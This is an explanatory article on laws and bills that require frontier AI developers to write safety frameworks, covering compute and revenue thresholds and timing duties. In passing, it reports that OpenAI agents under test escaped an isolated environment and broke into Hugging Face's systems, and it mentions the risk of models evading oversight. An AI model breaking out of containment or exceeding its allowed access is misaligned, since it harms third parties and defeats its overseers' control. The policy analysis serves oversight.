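# Planning requirements for frontier AI developers: what the law can ask for before a model is trained, used or released

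## What a planning requirement is and where the idea came from

A planning requirement is a legal duty on the developer of a very capable AI model to write a plan for finding, assessing and reducing the model's most serious risks. The developer must write the plan before a set point, such as training or release. Most versions also require the developer to publish the plan and follow it.

The duty falls on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Most US laws and bills draw the line at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's law and the bills modelled on it concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The plan is a safety framework, but it goes by several names. Anthropic, which makes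 the Claude models, calls its own a "responsible scaling policy"; the term in California's law is "frontier AI framework"; and some bills use "safety and security protocol".

Under a planning requirement, the legislature requires a company to have a plan and decides which subjects it must cover, and the company decides what the plan says. Officials can then hold the company to its promises, but they cannot order it to make better ones unless the law also gives them that power.

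### How planning differs from testing, licensing, liability and standards

Suppose a company is about to release a model that might help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under a planning requirement, the company must already have worked out how it would detect that ability and what it would do about it. A government could instead use one of four other tools.

Compulsory testing requires a company to hand its model to examiners, who choose the tests. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed this in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would make developers that use more than a set amount of computing power submit their models to a Department of Energy programme before putting them on the market. A company that writes a safety framework will normally test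 its model too, but it chooses the tests itself.

Licensing, as in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would keep a model off the market until a public authority had approved it. A company that faces only a planning requirement may release its model without anyone's permission, as long as it has written a plan and followed it.

Liability applies after the harm. If someone used the model to kill, the victims or the state could sue, and the prospect of damages might make the company careful beforehand. But the company would not have to write anything down, and the threat weakens as the possible harm grows, because no firm can pay more than it owns.

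When government writes the technical standards, officials rather than the company decide what counts as safe practice. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, develop risk-based standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm. Audits before release would verify that developers meet the federal safeguards. In the example of the amateur weapon-maker, the agency would decide what protection is adequate.

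Legislators often combine these tools, and a legislator can support compulsory plans and still think them far from sufficient. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from three members of the House of Representatives, would require safety frameworks. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, subject models to government safety standards, let the Commerce Secretary block a release, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

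### Why the developer writes the plan

One reason to let a developer decide what its plan contains is that it knows more about its model than officials do. It watches the training run, can test the model before anyone outside has access to it, and sees how its own staff use it. An official writing rules for the model would first have to get most of this information from the company.

This information matters more because frontier models are hard to regulate. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons. Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and developers may fail to detect them. Once a model is in wide use, stopping people from misusing it is difficult. Models can also spread quickly, which lets users get around the safeguards. The last two reasons also explain why the duty applies before release, because a company cannot recall a model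 that thousands of people have already copied.

The other half of the case is that a rule specifying particular tests or safeguards would need a settled view of which ones work, and there is none yet. Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom (2026), argues that the technology "moves faster than any law can keep up with" and that fixed rules will not work. Fathom has an interest in this argument, since it promotes private verification bodies as the alternative to fixed rules. The argument also supports any flexible regulation as much as it supports company-written plans. Still, his premise about speed is hard to dismiss. Even the SAFE AI draft, whose sponsors do want federal standards, would leave 18 months before most of its measures took effect, and Hashim calls that delay the draft's biggest problem given the pace of AI.

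An obvious objection to all this is that the company with the best information also has the most to gain from a lenient plan. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs said when she and her co-sponsors published the outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). She complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms.

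She could point to a recent incident. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got out of a testing environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), OpenAI had reduced the model's guardrails because the environment was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI knew more about that model than any regulator did, but it was still wrong about the isolation. The incident weakens the assumption that developers know their models well enough because they know them best, though it does not show that officials would have written a better plan. Much of the dispute over planning requirements is about whether outsiders can supply what developers miss.

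### If-then commitments

Most safety frameworks consist largely of promises that if a model shows capability X, the developer will have safeguard Y in place before going further.

For the model that might help an amateur make a weapon, the developer's plan could name the capability that would cause alarm, such as guiding a person with no laboratory training through the production of a dangerous pathogen. It would then name a test, which might have two groups of novices attempt harmless stand-in tasks, one with the model's help and one without. If the group with the model does much better, the model has crossed the risk threshold, and the plan calls for safeguards chosen in advance. These might include filters that block such requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights (the numerical parameters needed to run a copy). The developer delays the release until those safeguards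 work. If the two groups perform about the same, the developer may release the model without them.

Such a plan is attractive because people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can all accept it. A sceptic who expects no model to reach the threshold expects the promise to require little beyond the testing, while someone who expects a model to reach it next year gets a safeguard that applies when it does. A regulator therefore does not have to decide which of them is right.

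Anderljung and colleagues proposed an early form of the idea, in which the results of a risk assessment determine whether and how a developer deploys a model. The outcomes range from unrestricted release to no release, with release under safeguards as the common middle option. They also wanted developers to repeat the assessment after release when significant new information emerged, because later techniques can make a model more capable.

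A company-written plan is only as good as its parts, all of which the company supplies. A test that misses the capability never triggers the safeguard. Vague wording in the threshold, such as "significant uplift", gives a developer under commercial pressure room to argue that the threshold hasn't been reached. A filter that satisfies the plan may still fail against a determined user. An if-then plan also contains no commitment about dangers that nobody thought to name. This gap was visible from the start, since Anderljung and colleagues put unexpected capabilities first among their reasons for regulation.

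### From a 2023 paper to company policies

*Frontier AI Regulation* appeared in July 2023. Its 24 authors came from universities, research institutes and law and technology firms, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though according to a note in the paper, authorship did not imply agreement with every claim. They called for three things: processes for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and mechanisms to ensure compliance. To ensure compliance, they considered a supervisory authority with power to punish violations, and licences for deploying frontier models and potentially for developing them. They thought self-regulation was an important first step but unlikely to be enough.

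Licensing was a respectable position in the AI industry in 2023, and OpenAI openly advocated it. But voluntary plans came first. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Each company set capability levels in advance and tied safeguards to them.

Governments then asked other companies to do the same. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. Twenty companies have signed, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, European and voluntary schemes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS counts the commitments among the lightest of the nine and suggests that their terms reflect negotiation with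 the companies in the weeks before the summit. By late 2025, at least 12 companies had published a framework.

The planning requirement turns this practice into a duty, but it departs from the 2023 paper on one large point. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to follow standards set through a process with many participants. Under the laws that were later passed, each developer writes the standard it follows. A company within a law's scope can no longer decline to have a plan, as it could when the policies were voluntary.

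### The laws and bills

The first attempt to legislate in the United States, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in California, would have required much more. It would have placed obligations on providers of computing power and auditors as well as developers, and required a means of shutting a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report, published in June 2025, that emphasized transparency. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another Washington think tank, observed that state bills then moved away from liability and towards published safety protocols, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047.

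Wiener's second bill, SB 53, took that lighter form, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. That December, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Assemblymember Alex Bores's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois followed in 2026 with Representative Daniel Didech's SB 315. Bills in Michigan (H.B. 4668) and Massachusetts (S. 2630) were at earlier stages in mid-2026.

The European Union introduced a similar requirement through its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and a Code of Practice centred on a safety framework sets out how they can do so. CSIS found that the EU scheme covers more models and a wider set of harms than any US state law.

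CSIS also concluded that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law. That was a fair conclusion up to June 2026, when its analysis ends. Most federal proposals since then are more demanding.

The first of them began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. They split the draft into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), and the rules for the most powerful models went into the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). *Congress moves at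 tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists them as Representatives Trahan, Peters, Franklin, Subramanyam and Houchin. The bill would make frontier developers write plans for managing severe risks and submit to review by independent verification organisations, private bodies the government licenses to judge whether the plans are good enough. Trahan has since revised the text, and Obernolte has not put his name to the new version.

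The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act comes from Democrats Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November. The discussion draft followed on 2 December, according to the date on the news release that Targeted News Service carried. Schiff's MONITOR Act appeared the same week as the draft.

Anthropic has written a bill, AEGIS, and shared it privately with members of Congress. On 16 October, Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relayed the first report of the bill, which came from Politico. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes it as an early draft that would require developers to publish safety plans.

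The table gives the position on 4 December 2026.

| Law or bill | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | Law; duties for general-purpose models in application since August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models | July 2025 | Voluntary means of complying with the AI Act |
| California SB 1047 | September 2024 | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Law; in force since January 2026 |
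| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Law; planning duties begin in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 23 July 2026 | Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee; revised text in circulation |
| SAFE AI Act | 2 December 2026 | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Week of 30 November 2026 | Senate bill; not enacted |
| AEGIS | Public since 16 October 2026 | Anthropic's private draft |

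Congress has enacted none of the federal proposals. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the current one, the FRONTIER Act, in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in a midterm exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for a compulsory risk framework for frontier developers, but it expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

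## Which developers and models are covered

California, New York and Illinois use two tests to decide who must write and publish a safety framework. A company that trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations is a frontier developer and has a few light duties. It must write and publish a framework only if it is also a "large" frontier developer, which means that it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The EU has a lower computing threshold and no revenue test. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would add a test based on how much the company spends on AI.

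All of these numbers are proxies for whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, which nobody can measure before the model exists. Legislators can, however, find out how much computing power a company plans to use and how much money it has.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, mostly additions and multiplications, that computers perform to train a model. The threshold of 10^26 operations applies only to foundation models. The text of the Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as models that are trained on broad data, produce general outputs and can perform a wide range of tasks. Even a very large model would fall outside the law if it could only forecast the weather.

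The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. According to the expert report Governor Newsom commissioned, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the European regulator can also consider a model's size, training data, energy use, test results and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to a risky model that meets none of the numerical thresholds.

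Engineers estimate the compute of an ordinary training run with a rule of thumb:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. The formula multiplies by 6 because each parameter is used in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program calculates how to correct the model's errors.

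Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters (5 × 10^11) on 20 trillion tokens of data (2 × 10^13). Multiplying these two numbers together and then by 6 gives 6 × 10^25 operations, which is well over the EU threshold but only 60 per cent of the American one. If the developer uses another 5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards its successes, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26. This exceeds the American threshold, so the model counts as a frontier model.

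A model can cross the compute threshold months after its first training run ends, because California's definition adds the compute from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification to that of the original run. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same rule. So does the Illinois law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and the FRONTIER Act would adopt it too. A developer therefore has to keep a running total of the compute used to train and modify each model.

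In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much computing.

The definitions are less clear about companies that build on other people's models. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 9.9 × 10^25 operations to train and adds 2 × 10^24 of its own, bringing the total to just above 10^26. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing on the model. The start-up has contributed only 2 per cent of it, so on the most natural reading it is not a frontier developer. The two definitions also don't mention computing used to generate training data with another model, which can be a large part of the work.

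### How many models are over the line

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* claims that no current foundation model meets the 10^26 threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above current training runs. If so, the law currently applies to almost nothing.

The claim does not fit with the explainer's estimate that five to eight companies already fall under the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A company can be a large frontier developer only if it has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The claim and the estimate could both be true only if all of these companies had started training runs above the threshold and none had finished, which is hard to believe if the threshold was at least a hundred times higher than anything they had trained before. If those figures were right, no model would have reached the EU's threshold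 either.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* contradicts Brookings. It reports that a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations in training today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so any count relies partly on outside estimates, but the Brookings claim is almost certainly wrong.

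If the projections are roughly right, a compute threshold that only a few models exceed in 2026 will cover a large part of the industry by 2030, including many models no longer near the frontier. The law will then stay narrow mainly because of its revenue test.

### Training cost and company revenue

Earlier bills also used the cost of training. SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The version of the RAISE Act that the New York State Senate passed in June 2025 combined the same two thresholds.

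If a law covers only training runs that exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million, runs can fall outside it as computing gets cheaper. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the price halves, the same run costs $50 million and is no longer covered, though the model is just as capable. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, made either figure sufficient, according to the text from the Illinois General Assembly. That keeps such runs covered, but once computing costs less than $1 per 10^18 operations, any run that costs over $100 million also exceeds 10^26 operations, so the cost test doesn't cover any additional runs.

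New York has since replaced its cost test with California's revenue test. The original RAISE Act covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Hochul signed the act, she complained that it placed broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the law into line with California's.

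California's revenue threshold was originally $100 million. Legislators raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, and gave smaller frontier developers fewer duties. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a model and must report serious safety incidents, but only large ones must write and follow a safety framework.

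Revenue is easy to check, and counting affiliates' revenue stops a rich company from avoiding the test by placing its model in a subsidiary with little revenue. An affiliate is a business that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares an owner with it, so a minority investor's revenue would not normally count. But the test takes effect with a delay. A company whose annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 does not count as large until January 2028, however capable its models are in the meantime.

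A more serious weakness is that revenue measures only how much a developer sells. A laboratory with several billion dollars from investors and no product could train one of the most capable models in the world without being required to write a plan. Having no customers would limit some dangers, such as misuse by the public, but not others, such as theft of the model's weights or loss of control over the model inside the company.

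Geographic limits exclude few developers. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities. California's act has neither limit. Crowell & Moring interprets the laws to mean that, in practice, any developer whose models are available to users in California, New York or Illinois has to comply, which includes effectively every major frontier developer in the world.

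### Spending and the FRONTIER Act's two tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representative Obernolte introduced it, keeps the 10^26 test and adds two tiers above it. Each tier covers the previous 36 months, includes affiliates, and requires the developer to meet both a revenue test and a spending test.

- A large frontier developer has had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must write and publish a safety framework.
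- A very large frontier developer has had gross revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It must also submit to an adequacy assessment by an independent verification organisation.

Spending here includes training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however it is accounted for. A developer's status can change on the first day of any month, whereas the states look at revenue once a year.

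The revenue figure for the lower tier averages less than $17 million a year, so the $1 billion of spending decides most cases. This produces a different set of companies from the states' test. Consider a young laboratory that has earned $60 million and spent $2 billion over three years. It is too small to need a plan in California but would need one under the FRONTIER Act. An established software company that earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI over the same period is in the opposite position. (Both are assumed to have trained a model above 10^26.)

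Spending is a better guide than revenue to whether a company is at the frontier, because it reflects what the company puts into its models. But the bill also requires a minimum revenue, so it keeps part of the gap in the state laws. A laboratory with no revenue would fall outside both tiers even if it had spent $20 billion, and one with $4 billion in revenue and the same spending would need a plan but no adequacy assessment.

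| Law or bill | Model test | Company test for the duty to plan |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations; other criteria possible | None |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost | None |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute cost, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $5 million in compute on one frontier model and over $100 million in total |
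| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act as amended; Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Over 10^26 operations | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |

### Regulating models by size or companies by scale

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is the best-known attack on size thresholds. In passages reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so a large system would face strict standards even when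 it performed basic functions. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

His two complaints are not equally good. A law about discrimination in hiring or errors in medicine should look at where a system is used, but that approach works badly for catastrophic risk, because the danger comes from what the model can do for anyone who has access to it. An amateur who wants help with a pathogen will probably use an ordinary chatbot at home, which nobody would have classed as a high-risk setting.

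Governor Newsom's point about small models is stronger, and SB 53 does not address it. He signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047. It has the same compute threshold, and its revenue test exempts smaller developers from the duty to plan. If small models were the problem, SB 53 covers less of it than SB 1047 would have. The main change is that SB 53's duties are lighter, so they burden a company less if it is covered by mistake. The legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

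Distillation is the clearest way a small model can become dangerous. A developer uses a large model's answers to train a smaller one, which can acquire much of the larger model's ability with far less computing. For a smaller model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about 6 per cent of the threshold. That figure excludes the computing that went into the larger model.

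New York's original act also counted a model as a "frontier model" if it was distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. An earlier Senate print of the bill defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to give a smaller model similar or equivalent capabilities. The 2026 amendments removed the clause on distilled models.

Losing the clause narrowed the act's coverage, but by less than it seems, because the act's duties fell only on developers with more than $100 million in total computing costs. A small company that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would have been exempt anyway. The clause mattered mainly for large developers' own smaller models, which are often the ones most people use. Today a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic must plan for its frontier models, but the Californian and New York definitions don't extend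 that duty to a distilled model below 10^26 operations.

Better training methods have a similar effect. According to the committee's analysis, the computing needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm may fall as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 4 × 10^26 operations in 2026 and that number halves every year. By 2028 it takes 10^26, and a developer can produce it without being covered by the law. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more harmless models while missing some dangerous ones.

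Compute thresholds remain in use despite these objections because the alternatives are hard to apply. A capability test would measure danger more directly, but a developer would learn whether it was covered only after training the model, and the answer would depend on which tests it chose and how much effort it put into them. A developer can estimate its compute before training begins. SB 53 directs officials who review its definitions to favour tests that developers can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify. Developers can apply a compute threshold early and simply, but outsiders need access to the developer's records to verify the result.

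The alternative is to regulate companies by scale and make each one plan for everything it does. This would suit risks that don't come from a single model. A company's security against theft protects all its models, its staff may use several of them together, and a research method developed for one soon improves the others. A company-wide duty would also cover distilled models and remove the incentive to stop a training run just short of 10^26 operations, which Brookings reports as a concern among the threshold's critics. The drawback is that scale is a poor measure of danger. The duty would apply to a large firm with low-risk, unremarkable models but miss a small laboratory that found a much cheaper way to train a powerful one.

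Existing US laws compromise by using company size to decide who must plan, while requiring the plan to cover only models above the compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires a developer's safety framework to apply to each of its frontier models. A sensible improvement would be to keep using compute to decide which developers the law covers, but require a large developer's plan to also cover its smaller models with comparable capabilities. That would restore most of what New York gave up without extending the law to small firms.

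### Who can move the thresholds

The expert report behind SB 53 recommended having a way to update the numerical thresholds and to replace the metrics behind them if they stopped working. The EU comes closest to this because its regulator can already designate models on other grounds.

California, by contrast, lets only the legislature change the definitions that set its law's scope. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models with power to update the scope by regulation, and an early version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General, but legislators removed it. The Department of Technology must instead recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It may propose tests based on capability as well as new numerical thresholds, and it must follow any federal definition as far as that is consistent with the act's purposes.

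New York gives more power to its regulator, an office within the Department of Financial Services, which can make rules to implement the act. That power does not expressly cover the thresholds, though, and a company could challenge a rule that changed a figure the legislature had set. It would be safer for the office to recommend amendments in its annual report, due from 2028.

Unusually, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to decide at least every two years whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. Any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

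There is a reasonable case for letting the Under Secretary raise the thresholds. With more than 200 models above 10^26 by 2030, the regulator would need some way to exempt those that had fallen behind the frontier, and a power only to raise the thresholds assures small companies that an official cannot extend the law to them. But the bill also directs the Under Secretary to set the thresholds to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, allowing for advances in algorithms and hardware. Those advances are the main reason a threshold might need to come down. If the Under Secretary concluded that models at 5 × 10^25 had become dangerous, he or she would have no power under the bill to cover them, and Congress would have to pass another law.

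## At what stage the plan is due

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to keep one company-wide safety framework, but to publish a document about a particular model only when it releases that model. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required a written plan before training began. Months can pass between the start of training and release. During that time staff test the model and may use it in their work, and a thief could copy it. OpenAI had not yet released the model behind the Hugging Face breach, so the breach is the best test so far of rules that don't require a document about a model until its release.

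### One model from training to release

Suppose a company that already counts as a large frontier developer decides in December to build a new model. In January it starts pre-training, in which the model learns from a vast body of text, and in April it moves on to reinforcement learning. Staff test the model from May and use it for programming from July. The company releases it to customers in October and a substantially modified version the following March.

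Under SB 53, the company's framework must already be on its website in December, because the duty applies to the company as a whole. The first public document about this model is the transparency report, due by the day of release in October. Another transparency report is due when the modified version comes out in March. In the meantime, the company must send summaries to the state of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use.

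SB 1047 would have set earlier dates. The company would have needed a protocol in January, before pre-training, and a risk assessment in July, before its programmers started working with the model.

| Stage | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Written protocol, protection against theft and a shutdown capability | No document on the model; an existing large developer must already have a framework |
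| Training and testing | Developer follows the protocol | Developer follows its framework, which must describe how it protects unreleased weights |
| Internal use | Risk assessment and safeguards before first use; compliance statement to the Attorney General within 30 days | Framework must describe the review before extensive use; summaries of risk assessments go to the state |
| Release | Same assessment and safeguards, if not already in place | Transparency report at or before release |
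| Later modification | Yearly re-evaluation; pre-training duties apply again if fine-tuning is large enough | New transparency report if the modification is substantial |

A newcomer gets slightly more time under SB 53, because it need not publish a framework until it starts training its first frontier model.

### SB 1047's duties before training

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer to take several steps before "beginning to initially train" a model. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers, and be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, put senior staff in charge of following it, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the Attorney General.

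A full shutdown meant stopping the training run, the model and every derivative that the developer controlled. The protocol had to describe when the developer would order one. Before ordering it, the developer had to consider whether a sudden stop would disrupt critical infrastructure, since a hospital or power company might by then depend on the model. A developer that prepares for a shutdown before training does not have to work out during an emergency which machines are running the model.

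The protocol had to set out how the developer would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill's term for mass casualties, cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage and similarly serious harms. The developer also had to explain how its tests would allow for later changes, such as fine-tuning or giving the model access to tools. It had to state its commitments precisely enough for an outsider to check whether it had kept them. None of this required the developer to know what the finished model would be able to do.

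An earlier draft relied much more on foresight. Before training, the developer would have had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety. If it could, it would have been relieved of some duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* proposed amendments that removed this "limited duty exemption".

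More duties applied before the developer used the model for anything except training, "reasonable evaluation" or legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally. The model would therefore have had to pass much the same checks before employees could use it to write ordinary software as before it was released to the public.

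The exception for evaluation was necessary because a company cannot assess a model without running it. But it meant that the protocol written before training was the only plan that applied to the tests.

### Why SB 53 moved the main duties to release

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the pre-training duties and the shutdown requirement among the most controversial parts of SB 1047. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, in which a company publishes its model for others to copy and modify. That objection was weaker against the final text, which required a company to be able to shut down only the models and derivatives it controlled, not copies that others had downloaded.

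After the veto, State Senator Wiener left both requirements out of his second bill. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a weaker version of the shutdown rule, under which developers would have to disclose whether they could shut a model down but would not have to maintain the ability. The list of required disclosures in the committee's September analysis does not include this one.

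Politics explains much of the change, but the later deadline also suits a law about transparency. A transparency report summarises the results of risk assessments, which can't exist until there is a model to assess. The information is also most useful to customers and the public when they are about to get access. If the aim is to prevent harm, however, the date on which the model could first do damage matters more than the release date, and it may come much earlier.

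### Internal use under SB 53

SB 53's transparency report focuses on the deployment stage, as the Future of Privacy Forum says of the law as a whole, but the framework also has to cover some of what happens earlier. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a large developer must describe how it secures unreleased model weights. It must also explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

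With a standing framework, a company does not have to write a new plan for each training run. Frontier laboratories train many experimental models that they never release, and publishing a separate plan for each would create a lot of paperwork. But a company can also start an unusually risky run without writing anything new, as long as the run fits the framework's general terms.

Because of the word "extensively", a model could also do harm before the review takes place. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes giving a few staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks. The company saw failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new evaluations, improved the model's training and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. The failures occurred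 during what OpenAI called "limited internal use", which a developer could reasonably say was not extensive. SB 1047 would have required an assessment before even that limited use, unless the use counted as evaluation.

As another safeguard, California requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" it makes of the catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which the developer chooses and reports to the office in writing. The provision, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* reproduces, does not say that the office must agree to the schedule.

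Read literally, the provision requires the company to summarise the assessments it makes, but not to make a new one every three months. How often the company assesses a model depends on its own framework. If staff start using a model the day after the company files a summary, the state may also hear nothing about the model for three months, and by then the company may have released it.

The July 2025 version of the bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of internal use on a schedule that their protocols set in days. By September, legislators had replaced publication with confidential summaries.

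### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, began in an internal evaluation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the evaluation prompted models "to pursue advanced exploitation".

A transparency report could not have helped, because SB 53 did not require one until release. The act had been in force since January and covered OpenAI, so the company did have to have a framework. New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect.

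It is less certain whether OpenAI's framework had to cover this test. The committee's summary of SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but it does not define internal use. The term could mean only employees using a model for their work, or it could include every time the company runs the model. The broader reading fits better with the requirement to plan for a model that evades oversight, because developers are likely to see that behaviour first in tests. Even on that reading, the framework had to address only catastrophic risk, so it would have had to cover a break-in like this one only as a warning that the model might do something far worse.

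OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to comply with SB 53. The document also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU Code of Practice. Its risk assessment and mitigation processes apply to models OpenAI has released, and "in some cases internally with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". Agents that escape a test environment seem to fall within that phrase, but OpenAI did not say which cases it meant. SB 53 required OpenAI to write about internal use but let the company decide how much of it to cover.

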